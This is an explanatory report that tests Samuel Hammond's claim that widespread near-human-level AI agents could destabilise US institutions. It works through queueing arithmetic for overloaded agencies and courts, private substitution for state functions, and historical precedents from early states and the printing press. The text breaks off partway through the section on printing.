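# Could the rapid spread of near-human-level AI agents destabilise institutions? The argument and the record of earlier technological changes

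## The claim, and how agents could overwhelm an institution

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser or an email account, with little human direction between the steps. As agents have grown cheaper and more capable, economists and scholars of public administration have begun to ask what will happen to courts, agencies, firms and licensing systems, which took their present shape when only people could use them. Samuel Hammond, chief economist and director of AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), has given the most direct answer. In part VII of *Ninety-five theses on AI*, a list he posted on his newsletter, Second Best, in 2024, he claimed that the rapid diffusion of agents with roughly human-level reasoning and planning is "likely sufficient to destabilize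 most existing U.S. institutions". In the next thesis he turned to historical precedents, writing that the agricultural revolution, the printing press and industrialisation all featured regime changes "to varying degrees".

Testing the claim requires defining its terms. An institution is an organisation or a standing set of rules that performs a social function. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a society after its invention. An agent is near human level if it can reason and plan about as well as a competent person on most office tasks, though not all. "Destabilise" is harder to define because Hammond never says how much has to go wrong, but we can separate three grades of effect. An institution under strain works less well under the same rules, as when a court takes longer over every case. In reform, an institution changes its rules but keeps its function. In replacement, something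 else takes over its function. Destabilising an institution means pushing it past strain, so that it must reform under pressure or be replaced.

Hammond uses "regime change" to mean the replacement of the institutions that govern a country or, on a small scale, a single market. In the theses, the term appears next to state collapse. In the third part of the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays he wrote a year before the theses, it also covers what ride-hailing apps did to city taxi commissions. Such a broad term, qualified by "to varying degrees", makes the historical thesis easy to satisfy, because almost any large technology will have preceded some change of rules somewhere.

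The thesis about agents requires only that agents about as good as people spread quickly. It does not depend on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, or on an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their successors at a growing pace. Hammond covers that scenario in a separate thesis and expects it to cause state collapse or regime change even in the best case. The surrounding theses concern the remedy. Hammond argues that bureaucracies will need "firmware-level" reform of the civil service, procurement, administrative procedure and agency structure, and that Congress will have to legislate at a rate not seen since Franklin Roosevelt. Hammond also argues that extra layers of oversight on the government's own use of AI will raise the risk that government fails.

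Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, answered the list point by point in *I got 95 theses but a glitch ain't one*. He wanted the thesis about agents "even more generalized and unhedged", but gave no further argument for it. He disagreed with Hammond about the remedy, because he doubted that any available Congress could keep up. He thought it might be enough for Congress to get a few big things right and let the rest of the state react. He also thought that a government with no oversight of its own AI would certainly suffer systemic failure.

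### The argument in four premises

Hammond does not set his argument out step by step, but his theses, essays and testimony to Congress together yield four premises:

1. Many institutions rely on the effort that it costs people to use them.
2. Agents remove that effort.
3. Agents spread faster than institutions add capacity or change their rules.
4. Past technological transitions of this size changed regimes.

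The first three describe a mechanism that, on its own, explains only why institutions would come under strain. An office that receives more than it can handle works worse, but the argument that it will be replaced also assumes that it cannot reform in time. Hammond bases that assumption partly on the historical record and partly on a low opinion of American government. The mechanism also applies mainly to institutions that have to accept what outsiders send them, such as courts and benefits offices. Central banks and armies mostly do not, so the word "most" in the thesis needs some other support.

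Institutions' reliance on effort is easy to overlook because nobody planned it. An agency that must answer every request for records doesn't need a rule to limit requests while the trouble of drafting, waiting and appealing keeps their number down. Governments' enforcement of the law relies on effort in a similar way. Hammond notes in another thesis that laws presuppose imperfect enforcement, so easier monitoring makes every existing law stricter without a vote. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) gives an example. Human drivers often roll slowly past a stop sign at an empty junction, which is illegal, and police officers use their discretion. Tesla's driving software learned the habit from human drivers, and was subject to a recall by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration in 2022. Software made each rolling stop visible to a regulator, and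 the unwritten tolerance disappeared. The US federal courts, and the agencies that must take in public comments and information requests, are the places to check how far effort was limiting demand and whether AI agents have removed that limit.

The premise about speed is more open to doubt. In Part II of *AI and Leviathan*, Hammond holds that society's technological base is shifting faster than its institutions can follow, and he expects AI to spread much faster through private companies than through government. As evidence, Hammond (2023) notes in *White House Policy on AI*, his written testimony to a House subcommittee, that the White House budget office was already two years late in giving agencies the AI guidance required by a 2020 law. But that delay was in only one office, and companies can be slow too. The history of the electric motor and the record of companies now adopting agents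 are evidence of how fast a general technology comes into use. Ride-hailing is an example of fast adoption. Governments' responses to the agent incidents of 2026 are evidence about the other half of the premise, how fast rules can change.

Three past technological transitions, farming, printing and industrialisation, serve as the reference class for predicting the effects of AI. People remember them as transitions largely because so much changed around them. A fairer class would include technologies that spread just as widely and left governments in place. Hammond makes the problem worse in the last thesis of part VII of *Ninety-five theses on AI*, where he adds that seemingly minor technologies can also have large social effects. He cites social media in the Arab Spring and the "stirrup thesis", the idea that the stirrup helped to bring about feudalism. If minor technologies count, the class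 grows from three to hundreds, most of which changed no regime. The three large transitions also took very different lengths of time. In a conversation published by the Center for Humane Technology, Hammond said that he expected the coming one to be "much more compressed in time", which is a reason to worry about adaptation and also a reason to trust the precedents less.

### What agents can do now

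The usual measure of what AI agents can do is the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released early in 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra warned that the test contains few very long tasks and that METR often has to guess how long people would need for them. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of the stronger Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR also cautions that its tasks are mostly self-contained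 software problems with automatic scoring, that the human in the comparison resembles a new hire with little context, and that an 8-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. An update of November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), went beyond such problems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, the gains continued on tasks that a machine can check, but judgement lagged: METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. OpenAI's internal figures, reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, show that agents finished 46% of research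 tasks of that length without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes data of this kind from OpenAI and Google as evidence that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do in real work.

So agents are near human level on some office work and well short of it on the rest. They could still overload an institution, because demands take little time to make. A person can draft a request for records or an objection to a proposed rule in minutes or hours, well within the limits that METR and Naam disagree about. But deciding on a demand means judging whether an exemption applies or a complaint has merit, and METR's latest tests found models weakest at judgement. If that pattern holds, agents will add to an office's work before they can take over the decisions that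 cause the delay.

### Overload

Hammond's fullest account of overload is his testimony of December 2023. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone may ask a US federal agency for its records and appeal if the agency refuses. Hammond expected agents to automate the whole process of filing and appealing, after which people would request everything they could. An agency with more requests than it could fulfil would then suffer what he called a "de facto Denial of Service attack". In an ordinary attack of this kind, someone deliberately sends a server so many requests that it can no longer answer its real users. An agency could be overwhelmed without any attacker, and Hammond stressed that such requests are not a misuse of AI, merely "appropriate use at an unprecedented scale". He expected the same of public comments on regulations, and thought that widely available AI lawyers could quickly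 overwhelm the courts.

A simple queue shows why an office can run smoothly until shortly before it fails. Suppose that it can handle 100 cases a week on average, takes them one at a time in order of arrival, and receives them at random moments. If the handling times vary at random too (in the textbook version they follow an exponential distribution), then the mean time that a case spends in the system, from arrival to decision, is

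mean time in weeks = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

as long as arrivals stay below capacity. Multiplying that time by the arrivals per week gives the mean number of open cases.

| Arrivals per week | Mean time in the system | Mean number of open cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 weeks | 1 |
| 90 | 0.1 weeks | 9 |
| 97 | 0.33 weeks | 32 |
| 99 | 1 week | 99 |
| 105 | no stable value | grows by 5 a week |

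Raising arrivals from 90 to 97 cases a week, an increase of less than 8%, more than triples the average time each case takes. Two more cases a week triple it again. Above 100, the formula no longer applies because the average never settles. With 105 arrivals a week, the backlog grows by 5 cases a week. After a year, 260 cases are waiting, and a new case has to wait 2.6 weeks.

A small rise in filings is an irritation, but the backlog grows much faster if agents multiply them. At 270 arrivals a week, three times the original 90, an office that can process 100 a week falls behind by another 170 each week. After one year the backlog amounts to 88 weeks of work. The speed premise matters because the gap between the growth rates of filings and capacity determines how soon the office falls behind. If filings start at 90 a week and grow by 20% a year, while capacity grows by 3% a year, arrivals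 overtake capacity after about eight months. If filings double every year, this takes about two months.

This arithmetic omits the way long waits reduce demand. When a queue grows long, some people give up and others never apply, so arrivals fall until the wait is bearable again. An agent can wait on its user's behalf, checking the case every day and filing an appeal on the first day allowed, while the user barely notices. Once waiting takes no effort, a long queue deters nobody, and the office loses the feedback that used to keep its workload near its capacity.

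But offices can manage the load by charging a fee, asking for proof of identity, rejecting duplicates in bulk or sorting cases by type. They can also use agents themselves. In his testimony, Hammond expected agencies to adopt software that finds and releases records automatically, and thought government might end up more transparent and efficient. His example was the health care division of the Federal Trade Commission, where about 30 lawyers police competition across an entire industry and read tens of thousands of subpoenaed emails by hand. A language model could pick out the worst emails for a lawyer to verify. On this account, the danger lies in the period before the government catches up, and how long that will last is an empirical question.

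Hammond's second example is the drug regulator. The Food and Drug Administration approves around 50 new molecules in a typical year, and he asked whether it could handle 500, 5,000 or even 50,000. His answer was no, at least under business as usual. If the agency could process only 50 applications a year, receiving 500 in a single year would put it nine years behind, and receiving 5,000 would put it 99 years behind. However, the number of approvals doesn't show how many applications the staff could have handled. Drug applications are also harder to multiply than letters. As a sign of what was coming, Hammond cited a Google DeepMind model that had just predicted 380,000 new stable materials, but a company has to test a molecule on patients before it can apply for approval, and agents that write faster don't speed up those tests. The example fits a world in which AI speeds up drug development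 itself, but it is much weaker as a forecast of what agents will do merely by making applications easier to prepare.

### Substitution

An institution can also lose its function without being flooded with requests. This second mechanism works through transaction costs, the costs of finding partners, bargaining, monitoring and enforcing agreements. The economist Ronald Coase used them to explain why firms exist. When contractors are hard to find and monitor, it is cheaper to hire employees and give them orders. In Part II of *AI and Leviathan*, Hammond extends the reasoning to the state. A factory and its neighbours could in principle negotiate a price for the smoke, but there are too many neighbours, so a government estimates the damage and taxes the factory for it. On this view, much of what modern governments do substitutes for bargains that would cost too much to make.

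If agents could search, negotiate and monitor for almost nothing, some of those bargains would become possible, and private services could take over. Part III of *AI and Leviathan* lists candidates: AI arbitration of commercial disputes, insurers that replace occasional inspections with continuous monitoring of product safety, private schools with AI tutors, and gated communities that provide their own policing. Hammond models them all on the airport, where travellers accept searches and cameras as a condition of entry. He cites ride-hailing apps, which replaced the taxi commission's licence with ratings and tracking, as a small-scale precedent.

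Easier monitoring can also favour the state over private actors, and Hammond himself cites evidence of this. The economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso studied the US federal bureaucracy from 1817 to 1905, comparing places that railways and telegraph lines reached at different times. They found that the bureaucracy grew as it became easier for politicians to monitor distant officials. Easier monitoring could enlarge the state again.

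Hammond has two reasons for expecting a net weakening of liberal governments this time. The first is that the US constitution restrains the government from collecting many kinds of evidence, such as forced testimony from an accused person, whereas a private company can make intrusive monitoring a condition of entry or employment. The second is that he expects companies to adopt AI sooner than government agencies. The legal difference explains why surveillance would move to private companies, but it explains less well why functions that the law reserves to the state would move. For example, nobody may sell a new drug on the strength of a private reviewer's opinion, however good the reviewer. Private alternatives should therefore replace state functions fastest where the law already allows them, as in schooling, security and the settlement of contract disputes, and slowest where only the state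 has the power to decide. Taxi licensing was one of the functions reserved to the state, so what happened to it is worth examining closely.

The two mechanisms interact. Long waits at a court make private arbitration more attractive, and each dispute that moves to arbitration shortens the wait for the rest. Overload could therefore end with a court that works tolerably well but decides a shrinking share of disputes. This would be replacement as defined above, and it could happen without any dramatic failure.

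### A state too strong or too weak

Both mechanisms would tend to make the state do less, which Bullock, Hammond and Krier treat as one of two ways a free society could fail. They borrow a framework from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the power of the state and the power of society balance. Outside the corridor, the state is either a "despotic Leviathan", strong enough to suppress society, or an "absent Leviathan", too weak to keep order, provide basic services or protect rights. (Leviathan was Thomas Hobbes's name for the sovereign state.) The state and society each keep trying to gain power over the other, and a new technology can shift the balance.

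AI could strengthen or weaken states by changing legibility, the political scientist James C. Scott's term for how well a state can see and measure the society it governs, through registers of births, say, or financial reports. With capable AI, a government could analyse camera feeds and payment records as they come in, and it might see far more than any government has before. Citizens and companies could use the same systems to build financial structures too intricate for an auditor to follow. Even if nobody meant to hide anything, billions of agents acting for their users could generate more activity than officials can track. Bullock and colleagues describe the result as an arms race and do not say which side will win. Hammond, writing alone in 2023, leaned towards expecting weak states in the liberal democracies, while in Part I of *AI and Leviathan* he put liberal democracy on a "knife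 edge" between a strong state and a weak one. A forecast that allows for both a stronger and a weaker state is hard to refute, so the evidence has to come from particular institutions.

The paper sorts effects on government into three levels, following earlier research on digital administration. The micro level is the single decision or task, such as whether to audit a tax return. The meso level is the organisation, including its structure and how it divides decisions between staff and machines. At the macro level, legislatures and voters set the goals that agencies pursue. An effect can be good at one level and bad at another. The US tax service, for instance, automatically starts audits of people who claim a credit for low earners, because their returns are simple enough for software that follows fixed rules. The burden falls disproportionately on Black single mothers. A more capable system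 could weigh circumstances and also handle the complicated returns of the rich, which would be an improvement at the micro level. But better individual decisions would not settle who is accountable for the system's mistakes, or whether it responds when elected officials change policy.

The levels also help explain why an office might buy good AI and gain little capacity. Bullock and colleagues cite a field evaluation of a government system for detecting tax fraud. The model correctly identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed on site that the firms did not exist. But the tax department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for acting on the model's warnings. A process can handle cases only as fast as its slowest step, which here was the organisation's follow-up.

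The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that does at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults on many different kinds of mental work. Hammond's 2024 thesis requires only agents that are roughly as good as people. The paper's points about fully automated bureaucracies therefore don't apply to the agents of 2026, but its points about legibility and the volume of activity largely do.

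### The scenario with dates

In Part III of *AI and Leviathan* (September 2023), Hammond set out a timeline for these mechanisms. He called it informed speculation, useful for planning, and said its main condition was that the US government "evolves minimally or not at all".

In this timeline, synthetic text and images come to dominate the internet between 2024 and 2027, and companies automate routine paperwork. By 2029 developers can build an AI indistinguishable from a person on most tasks, a date Hammond took from a forecast by the research group Epoch AI. Emails from AI lobbyists and calls in imitated local accents flood the offices of Congress. From 2032 to 2035, the agencies that date from the New Deal and the Great Society begin to break down. Some suffer denial-of-service attacks of the kind he described in his testimony. New drugs pile up at the regulator, and grey markets and state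 laws emerge to bypass it. The tax service audits an ever smaller share of returns. AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, which start to triage disputes by type, and more and more civil and commercial cases move to private arbitration, where an AI judge can read the evidence and rule in an afternoon. By the end of the 2030s, private contractors carry out much of what the federal government used to do. After 2040, only a scattering of well-run local jurisdictions keeps the United States from counting as a failed state.

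In Hammond's scenario, human-level AI arrives in 2029 and overwhelms courts and agencies three to six years later, in 2032–2035. Hammond doesn't derive this lag. It follows from the condition that government hardly changes, which is the speed premise in its strongest form, so the scenario illustrates the premise but gives no evidence for it. He lists what would hold the United States back: review between agencies, litigation, the Senate filibuster, procurement rules, a shortage of talent and opposition from public-sector unions. Over the same years, high-trust countries with ministerial systems carry out sweeping civil service reforms in his scenario. On his account, then, whether the same agents lead to replacement or reform depends on how quickly a government can change its rules.

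## Agriculture and the first states

Farming is the oldest of Hammond's three precedents, and the political change that followed it was as large as any known. Nobody lived under a state twelve thousand years ago, and almost everybody does now. In nearly every part of the world, farming came before the state. Scholars broadly agree that the two are connected but disagree about how, and the dates show that the connection worked very slowly.

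### From the first crops to the first states

In the Fertile Crescent, an arc of land from the Levant to Iraq, people began to sow wild cereals around 9500 BCE. About a thousand years later they were growing domesticated wheat and barley, plants that human selection had altered. Permanent settlement there began even before the sowing, and Scott, in *Against the Grain* (2017), credits it to hunters and foragers who could draw on several sources of food. In Mexico, by contrast, people had domesticated squash by about 8000 BCE and maize by about 7000 BCE but lived in permanent villages only from about 2000 BCE. The state centred on Monte Albán, in the Oaxaca Valley, formed in the last few centuries BCE. In both regions at least six thousand years passed between the first crops and the first state.

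The earliest states arose in southern Iraq. Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring (2023), in *The Economic Origins of Government*, count six settlements on the plain there around 5500 BCE, 54 around 4500 BCE and 511 around 3500 BCE. Cities existed by about 4000 BCE, most of them clusters of self-governing neighbourhoods. Uruk had public buildings by about 3900 BCE, writing appeared around 3300 BCE, and after about 2900 BCE some cities governed a wider territory. Much of the plain was under water until about 3500 BCE, and its inhabitants lived on fish, waterfowl and the milk and meat of their animals. The first cities therefore grew up among people who did little farming, although others in the region had farmed for thousands of years.

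Farming also spread slowly. It crossed Europe at an average of about one kilometre a year and reached Britain around 4000 BCE. Foragers who met farmers did not have to take up farming. Scott quotes the archaeologist Melinda Zeder, who concluded that neither the presence of suitable species nor the arrival of the techniques was enough to make people live mainly by producing food.

### The measured lag

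Borcan, Olsson and Putterman (2021), in *Transition to agriculture and first state presence*, measured the time between the transition to agriculture and the first state. Their sample covers the territories of 159 countries, using the borders of 2000, which together hold over 90% of the world's population. They date the transition to when a substantial population in some part of the territory lived mainly on crops and domestic animals, which was considerably later than the first cultivation. Following Max Weber, they define a state as a body that upholds a claim to the monopoly of legitimate force. Archaeological evidence of such claims is rare, so they looked for traces of organisation above the tribe, such as armies and monumental buildings. They exclude simple chiefdoms but count a paramount chiefdom, which takes in several substantial chiefdoms, as a proto-state. A full state also has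 specialised administrators and soldiers. By these criteria, the first proto-state appeared in Iraq between 3500 and 3401 BCE, and the first full state in 3400 BCE.

In the eight countries where states arose without an existing state to copy (Iraq, Iran, Egypt, India, Pakistan, China, Mexico and Peru), the first state appeared an average of 3,406 years after agriculture. The average lag was 3,100 years where the first state grew out of internal politics, and 2,731 years, or about ninety generations, where outsiders imposed it.

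The averages hide a wide spread, from about 5,000 years in Turkey to 600 in Angola. For the 151 countries outside the original eight, Borcan and colleagues fit the line

state age = 0.43 × time since farming − 0.40

with both quantities in thousands of years before 2000 CE. On this line, a territory that came to rely on farming 8,000 years ago got its first state about 3,000 years ago, after a lag of 5,000 years. One that came to rely on farming 3,000 years ago waited only about 2,100 years. Late adopters had neighbours with states, whom they could imitate and often had to resist.

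This correlation doesn't show that farming caused states, since a favourable climate could have encouraged both. When Borcan and colleagues control for climate, geography and distance from the original states, farming that began a thousand years earlier is associated with a state that arose 317 years earlier, compared with 430 without the controls. The comparison also uses modern borders, and farming may have begun in one part of a country and the state in another, as the marshes of southern Iraq suggest. The order of events is better evidence, because farming came before the state almost everywhere. In the few exceptions, such as Somalia, the two arrived together.

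But farming also existed for a very long time without states. In 3000 BCE it was the main source of food in at least part of 67% of the countries in the sample, but only 4% had a state. By 1000 BCE the figures were 77% and 15%. People invented farming in 12 places, according to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History's *New Clues to the Origins of Agriculture*, while Borcan and colleagues find that states arose independently in six regions. Farming alone therefore cannot explain why some farming societies formed states and others did not.

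### Surplus or seizure

The usual explanation for the first states, which goes back to Adam Smith, is that farmers grew more food than they needed, and the surplus could feed rulers, soldiers and scribes. Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021), in *The Origin of the State*, object that the surplus would not have lasted. In a society without modern medicine or contraception, more food meant more surviving children, until the population had grown enough to consume the extra food. Hunters had improved their techniques for thousands of years, and their numbers had grown, yet they had remained in small groups without rulers. The change from foraging to farming took millennia, so the population had time to absorb those gains as well.

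Mayshar and colleagues think the rise of states depended on whether anyone could take farmers' food. Cereals ripen together, so farmers must harvest them within a short period and store them for the year. Stored grain is compact and durable, so a tax collector can carry part of it away. Cassava can stay in the ground until someone wants to eat it, and it rots soon after harvest. A village living on cassava could therefore produce more than it needed and still have almost nothing that a distant ruler could take.

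On this account, taxation can come before surplus. Suppose farmers grow only as much grain as they need, and a ruler starts to take a share. The population shrinks, so the remaining farmers each have more land and produce more. Eventually each grows more than a family needs, and the ruler lives on the difference. Stored grain also attracts bandits, which gives farmers a reason to accept protection from a ruler who taxes them at a predictable rate.

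Mayshar and colleagues tested the idea with the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a compilation of data on more than 1,200 pre-industrial societies that grades political hierarchy on five levels, from no authority beyond the local community to a large state. Societies that lived mainly on cereals ranked 0.70 levels higher than the rest. However, hierarchy might have led to cereal farming, because rulers could have made their subjects grow grain. Mayshar and colleagues therefore used a measure that rulers could not control, which was how many more calories per hectare the best cereal could yield than the best root or tuber in the local climate without irrigation. This advantage predicts which crop people grew. If it affects hierarchy only through the choice of crop, it can be used to estimate the effect of cereals, which is a little over one level, roughly the step from a large chiefdom to a state. The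 overall productivity of the land had no detectable effect once they took cereals into account.

Most of the societies in the *Atlas* date from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, long after the first states, and isolated peoples are over-represented. Mayshar and colleagues therefore ran further tests. One used the exchange of crops between the Americas and the Old World after Columbus, which changed what each region could grow. Hierarchy increased where the new crops raised the advantage of cereals, but not where they only raised yields. Another test compared archaeological sites from before and after farming arrived. Traces of complex societies became more common only in areas where farming probably began with cereals.

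The result from the *Atlas* is sensitive to how the data are analysed. In a replication also titled *The Origin of the State*, Cook, Duprey and colleagues (2023) reproduced the main estimates from the original data and code, then varied the choices behind them. When they capped the top 3% of values for the cereal advantage, the estimate that also controls for land productivity fell by half and lost statistical significance. Among societies that farmed, those that relied more on farming had more hierarchy, whatever the crop. In one version with added controls for climate, land productivity predicted hierarchy and cereals did not. The replication covers only the *Atlas* and does not test the evidence from the exchange of crops or from archaeology.

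Opie and Atkinson (2025) used a different method and found some support for the role of grain. In *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, they placed 868 cultures on a family tree of the world's languages and estimated the order in which the cultures' traits had appeared. Grain cultivation most likely came before states, and it predicted later taxation. Intensive agriculture, the supposed source of the surplus, was as likely to be a result of states as a cause. Opie and Atkinson caution that a causal reading depends on their model's assumptions and that some of their samples are small. Together, the studies give good reason to doubt that surplus alone was enough to produce states. Grain could plausibly have been the decisive factor, but that remains unsettled.

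### Canals, conflict and the way out

The surplus and grain accounts both start from what a ruler could take. Allen and colleagues ask whether people might have wanted a government. Farming in southern Iraq depended on river water, and around 2850 BCE a river broke through its banks and changed course, which takes weeks. Farmers on the abandoned stretch could leave or dig a long canal, which several communities would have to build and maintain together. If governments exist to extract, they should avoid land that has just lost its water and its taxable harvest, but if they exist to coordinate, they should form there, where people need them most.

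Allen and colleagues divided the plain into five-kilometre squares and followed them through five archaeological periods, from 3900 to 2700 BCE. They compared squares that lost their river with squares whose access to water had not changed. Losing the river raised the chance that a square belonged to a state by 14 percentage points, against an average of 6%. The increase came entirely from new states, not from the expansion of old ones. The chance of having a canal rose by 12 percentage points, and records of tribute in the nearest city became twice as likely.

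This is the clearest causal evidence on the subject, though it comes from a single region. By Borcan and colleagues' dates, Iraq had already had a full state for more than five hundred years when the river moved. The natural experiment is therefore better evidence of why further states formed nearby than of how the first one arose. The effect appears only where the population was already dense and the terrain made cooperation especially worthwhile, so need alone was not enough to produce states. Allen and colleagues suggest that elsewhere migration or a nomadic life was often the better choice.

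The best-known theory that war made the state also depends on whether people could leave. In 1970 the anthropologist Robert Carneiro argued that conflict produced rulers where the losers had nowhere to go. A defeated group in the Amazon basin could move to other good land, but one in the valleys of coastal Peru, between the mountains and the sea, had to submit. Borcan and colleagues report a worldwide test by the economist David Schönholzer, who found that states came earlier where barren land surrounded productive farmland. Population density before the state formed made little difference to this effect, and towns grew up afterward. According to *The Origins of States*, a blog post on a later paper by Schönholzer and Pieter François, the type of crop does not explain the pattern.

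Mayshar and colleagues reply that the Maya built states on maize in country without such barriers. Borcan and colleagues note that Mesopotamia, which was hemmed in and also relied on cereals, had states millennia earlier, though the Maya may simply have started farming later. The theories are compatible, since stored grain is worth fighting over and people who cannot leave are easier to tax. Of the intermediate steps that Borcan and colleagues could measure, division into social classes was more closely associated with political authority above the village in 2000 and 1000 BCE than towns or dense population were. A ruling class could have arisen in any of the ways these theories describe.

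### Early states as fragile

Scott thinks early states had trouble keeping their people, as would be expected if leaving was often the better choice. In his account, as Australian Book Review summarises it, these states were liable to collapse, crowding exposed them to epidemics, and they had to hold much of their population in bondage. They replaced the people they lost with captives, especially women of childbearing age. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) relates Scott's comparison of foragers, who usually reached old age if they survived childhood, with farmers, who faced disease, war and forced labour. Scott concludes that intensive grain farming suited the state better than the people who did the work.

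Scott's account is hard to reconcile with the finding that Iraqi farmers formed governments because they needed canals. Allen and colleagues suggest that both could hold, because a government needs some power of enforcement to coordinate anything and can then use that power to repress people and extract resources from them. A state might therefore begin by agreement and survive by force. In Scott's account, people could also live under a state, see it fail and go back to managing without one, so the move to state rule was not a single event.

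Before the first states formed in southern Iraq, the basic unit of society was the lineage, a large kin group that settled disputes among its members and provided public goods locally. Lineages kept these functions under the new states. Allen and colleagues describe a ruler, the *lugal*, whose relationship to the heads of lineages was much like each head's relationship to his own kin, and who relied on them to carry out decisions and deliver tribute. The state took over matters between lineages, such as the sharing of water. In the terms set out earlier, this was closer to reform than to replacement, at least at first.

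The case thus supports the premise that past transitions changed regimes, but farming itself overtook no institution within a lifetime. Where change came quickly, something other than farming determined its speed. The river shift of about 2850 BCE produced new states by 2700 BCE, and in 40 countries the first state arrived from outside after 1450 CE, mostly through European colonisation. In those countries, Borcan and colleagues find no correlation between when farming began and when the first state appeared.

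## Printing, the Reformation and the English Civil War

Printing reached most of Europe's largest cities within fifty years, whereas farming took thousands of years to spread. Within two centuries, Europe went through the Reformation, a civil war in England and the peace settlement of 1648, all of which Hammond connects with the press. The evidence is much better than for the first states because the presses left dated books, and economists have used the books to compare cities with and without printers.

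### The spread of the press

Johannes Gutenberg and his partners began printing with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450. By 1480 more than 120 cities had presses, according to Zhao's *Rethinking “Distance From”* (2023). Dittmar's *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011) counts 205 by 1500. These were only 11% of the cities and towns in his comparison, but they included 60 of the 100 largest.

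Output grew even faster than the number of presses. Printers had produced nearly eight million books by 1500, perhaps more than scribes had copied in the previous thousand years. In *Charting the “Rise of the West”*, Buringh and van Zanden (2009) estimate that Western Europe produced some 3 million books in 1550 alone, more than all the manuscripts of the fourteenth century (quoted in Our World in Data). They think lower prices and higher literacy probably explain the growth.

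The real price of a book fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, and most of the fall came early. Dittmar cites an estimate that English book prices fell by 75% between 1450 and 1530, then stayed roughly level until the late eighteenth century. Printing technology hardly changed between 1500 and 1800.

The main obstacles to setting up a press were knowledge and money. Casting durable type required a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony, and printers kept the recipe to themselves. The first known printed description of the process dates from 1540. Most early printers were Germans who had learned the trade from Gutenberg, his partners or their apprentices. A complete set of equipment cost as much as a craftsman earned in four to ten years. The law was hardly an obstacle, because printing was a new occupation that no guild's rules covered, and governments and the Church left it largely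 alone for the first fifty years. Those who later objected to what printers sold had to impose controls on an established trade.

### Luther and the Protestant cities

In 1517 Martin Luther, who taught theology at Wittenberg in Saxony, wrote ninety-five theses against the Church's sale of indulgences, which promised buyers a reduced punishment for their sins. By the end of the year printers as far away as Basel had issued his writings, and by January 1518 papal theologians in Rome were examining the theses. Rubin (2012) reports in *Printing and Protestants* that Luther's 30 publications sold more than 300,000 copies by 1520. Zhao cites an estimate that German printers produced some ten million copies of pamphlets between 1518 and 1530. A typical pamphlet was about eight pages long, cheap, easy to hide, and written to be read aloud to people who could not read.

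Earlier reformers did not have the printing press. A church council had the Bohemian preacher Jan Hus burned in 1415, a generation before Gutenberg's press. His followers kept control of much of Bohemia, so a reform movement could take over a country without printing. But their movement never spread across Germany as Luther's did.

Luther's movement changed institutions quickly. In a city that accepted it, the council typically brought in sympathetic preachers. The clergy then lost their privileges, and the Church lost its property. Fifty of the 65 imperial cities, which answered to the emperor rather than a local prince, accepted the Reformation at least for a time. Prussia became officially Protestant in 1525 and Hesse in 1526. Less than ten years after Luther's theses, councils and princes in such places had taken over the Church's functions, which this report calls replacement. Elsewhere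 the Church reformed and survived. Many Austrian cities had turned Protestant by 1560 but were Catholic again by the end of the century.

Other things besides print helped Luther. Some councils wanted the Church's property, and in the northern trading cities a wealthy middle class with little political power used the new faith against the established families. Rubin also mentions the argument that the Ottoman advance into central Europe led the pope and the emperor to make concessions to the reformers. Without an estimate of how much the presses added, we could easily credit them with the effects of these other causes.

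### Did presses make cities Protestant?

The historians Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin, who wrote a classic history of the early book, dismissed as "ridiculous" the thesis that the Reformation was the child of the press. To test it, Rubin recorded whether each city in central and western Europe had a press by 1500 and whether it was Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600.

Before any adjustment, cities with presses were, if anything, less likely to turn Protestant, which is the opposite of what the thesis predicts. But printers preferred large cities, and large cities were less likely to convert unless they were free of a prince. Rubin therefore adjusted for population, political status, trade, the presence of a university or bishop, and the distance to Wittenberg and to Zürich, where Huldrych Zwingli led a separate reform. After these adjustments, cities with presses were about 10 percentage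 points more likely to be Protestant in 1560 and 1600, but there was no clear effect in 1530, when the pamphlets should have mattered most.

An adjustment can only remove differences that somebody has measured. The Church was one of the printers' best early customers and ordered indulgences, ordinances and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks. Cities full of literate churchmen might have attracted printers and also resisted Luther, which would hide part of the effect of the press. To get around this, Rubin used distance from Mainz. Because the technique was secret and spread with the people who knew it, cities near Mainz were more likely to have a press by 1500. As with Mayshar and colleagues' measure of the cereal advantage, the method works only if being near Mainz affected a city's religion in no other way. The estimates grew a great deal:

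| Year | Effect of a press after adjustment | Effect using distance from Mainz |
|---|---|---|
| 1530 | no clear effect | 52.1 points |
| 1560 | 9.4 points | 43.6 points |
| 1600 | 11.0 points | 28.7 points |

Each figure is the increase in a city's chance of being Protestant. The decline in the last column is consistent with presses mattering most at the start and politics becoming the main influence later. The published version, Rubin (2014), gives the 1600 result as at least 29 percentage points.

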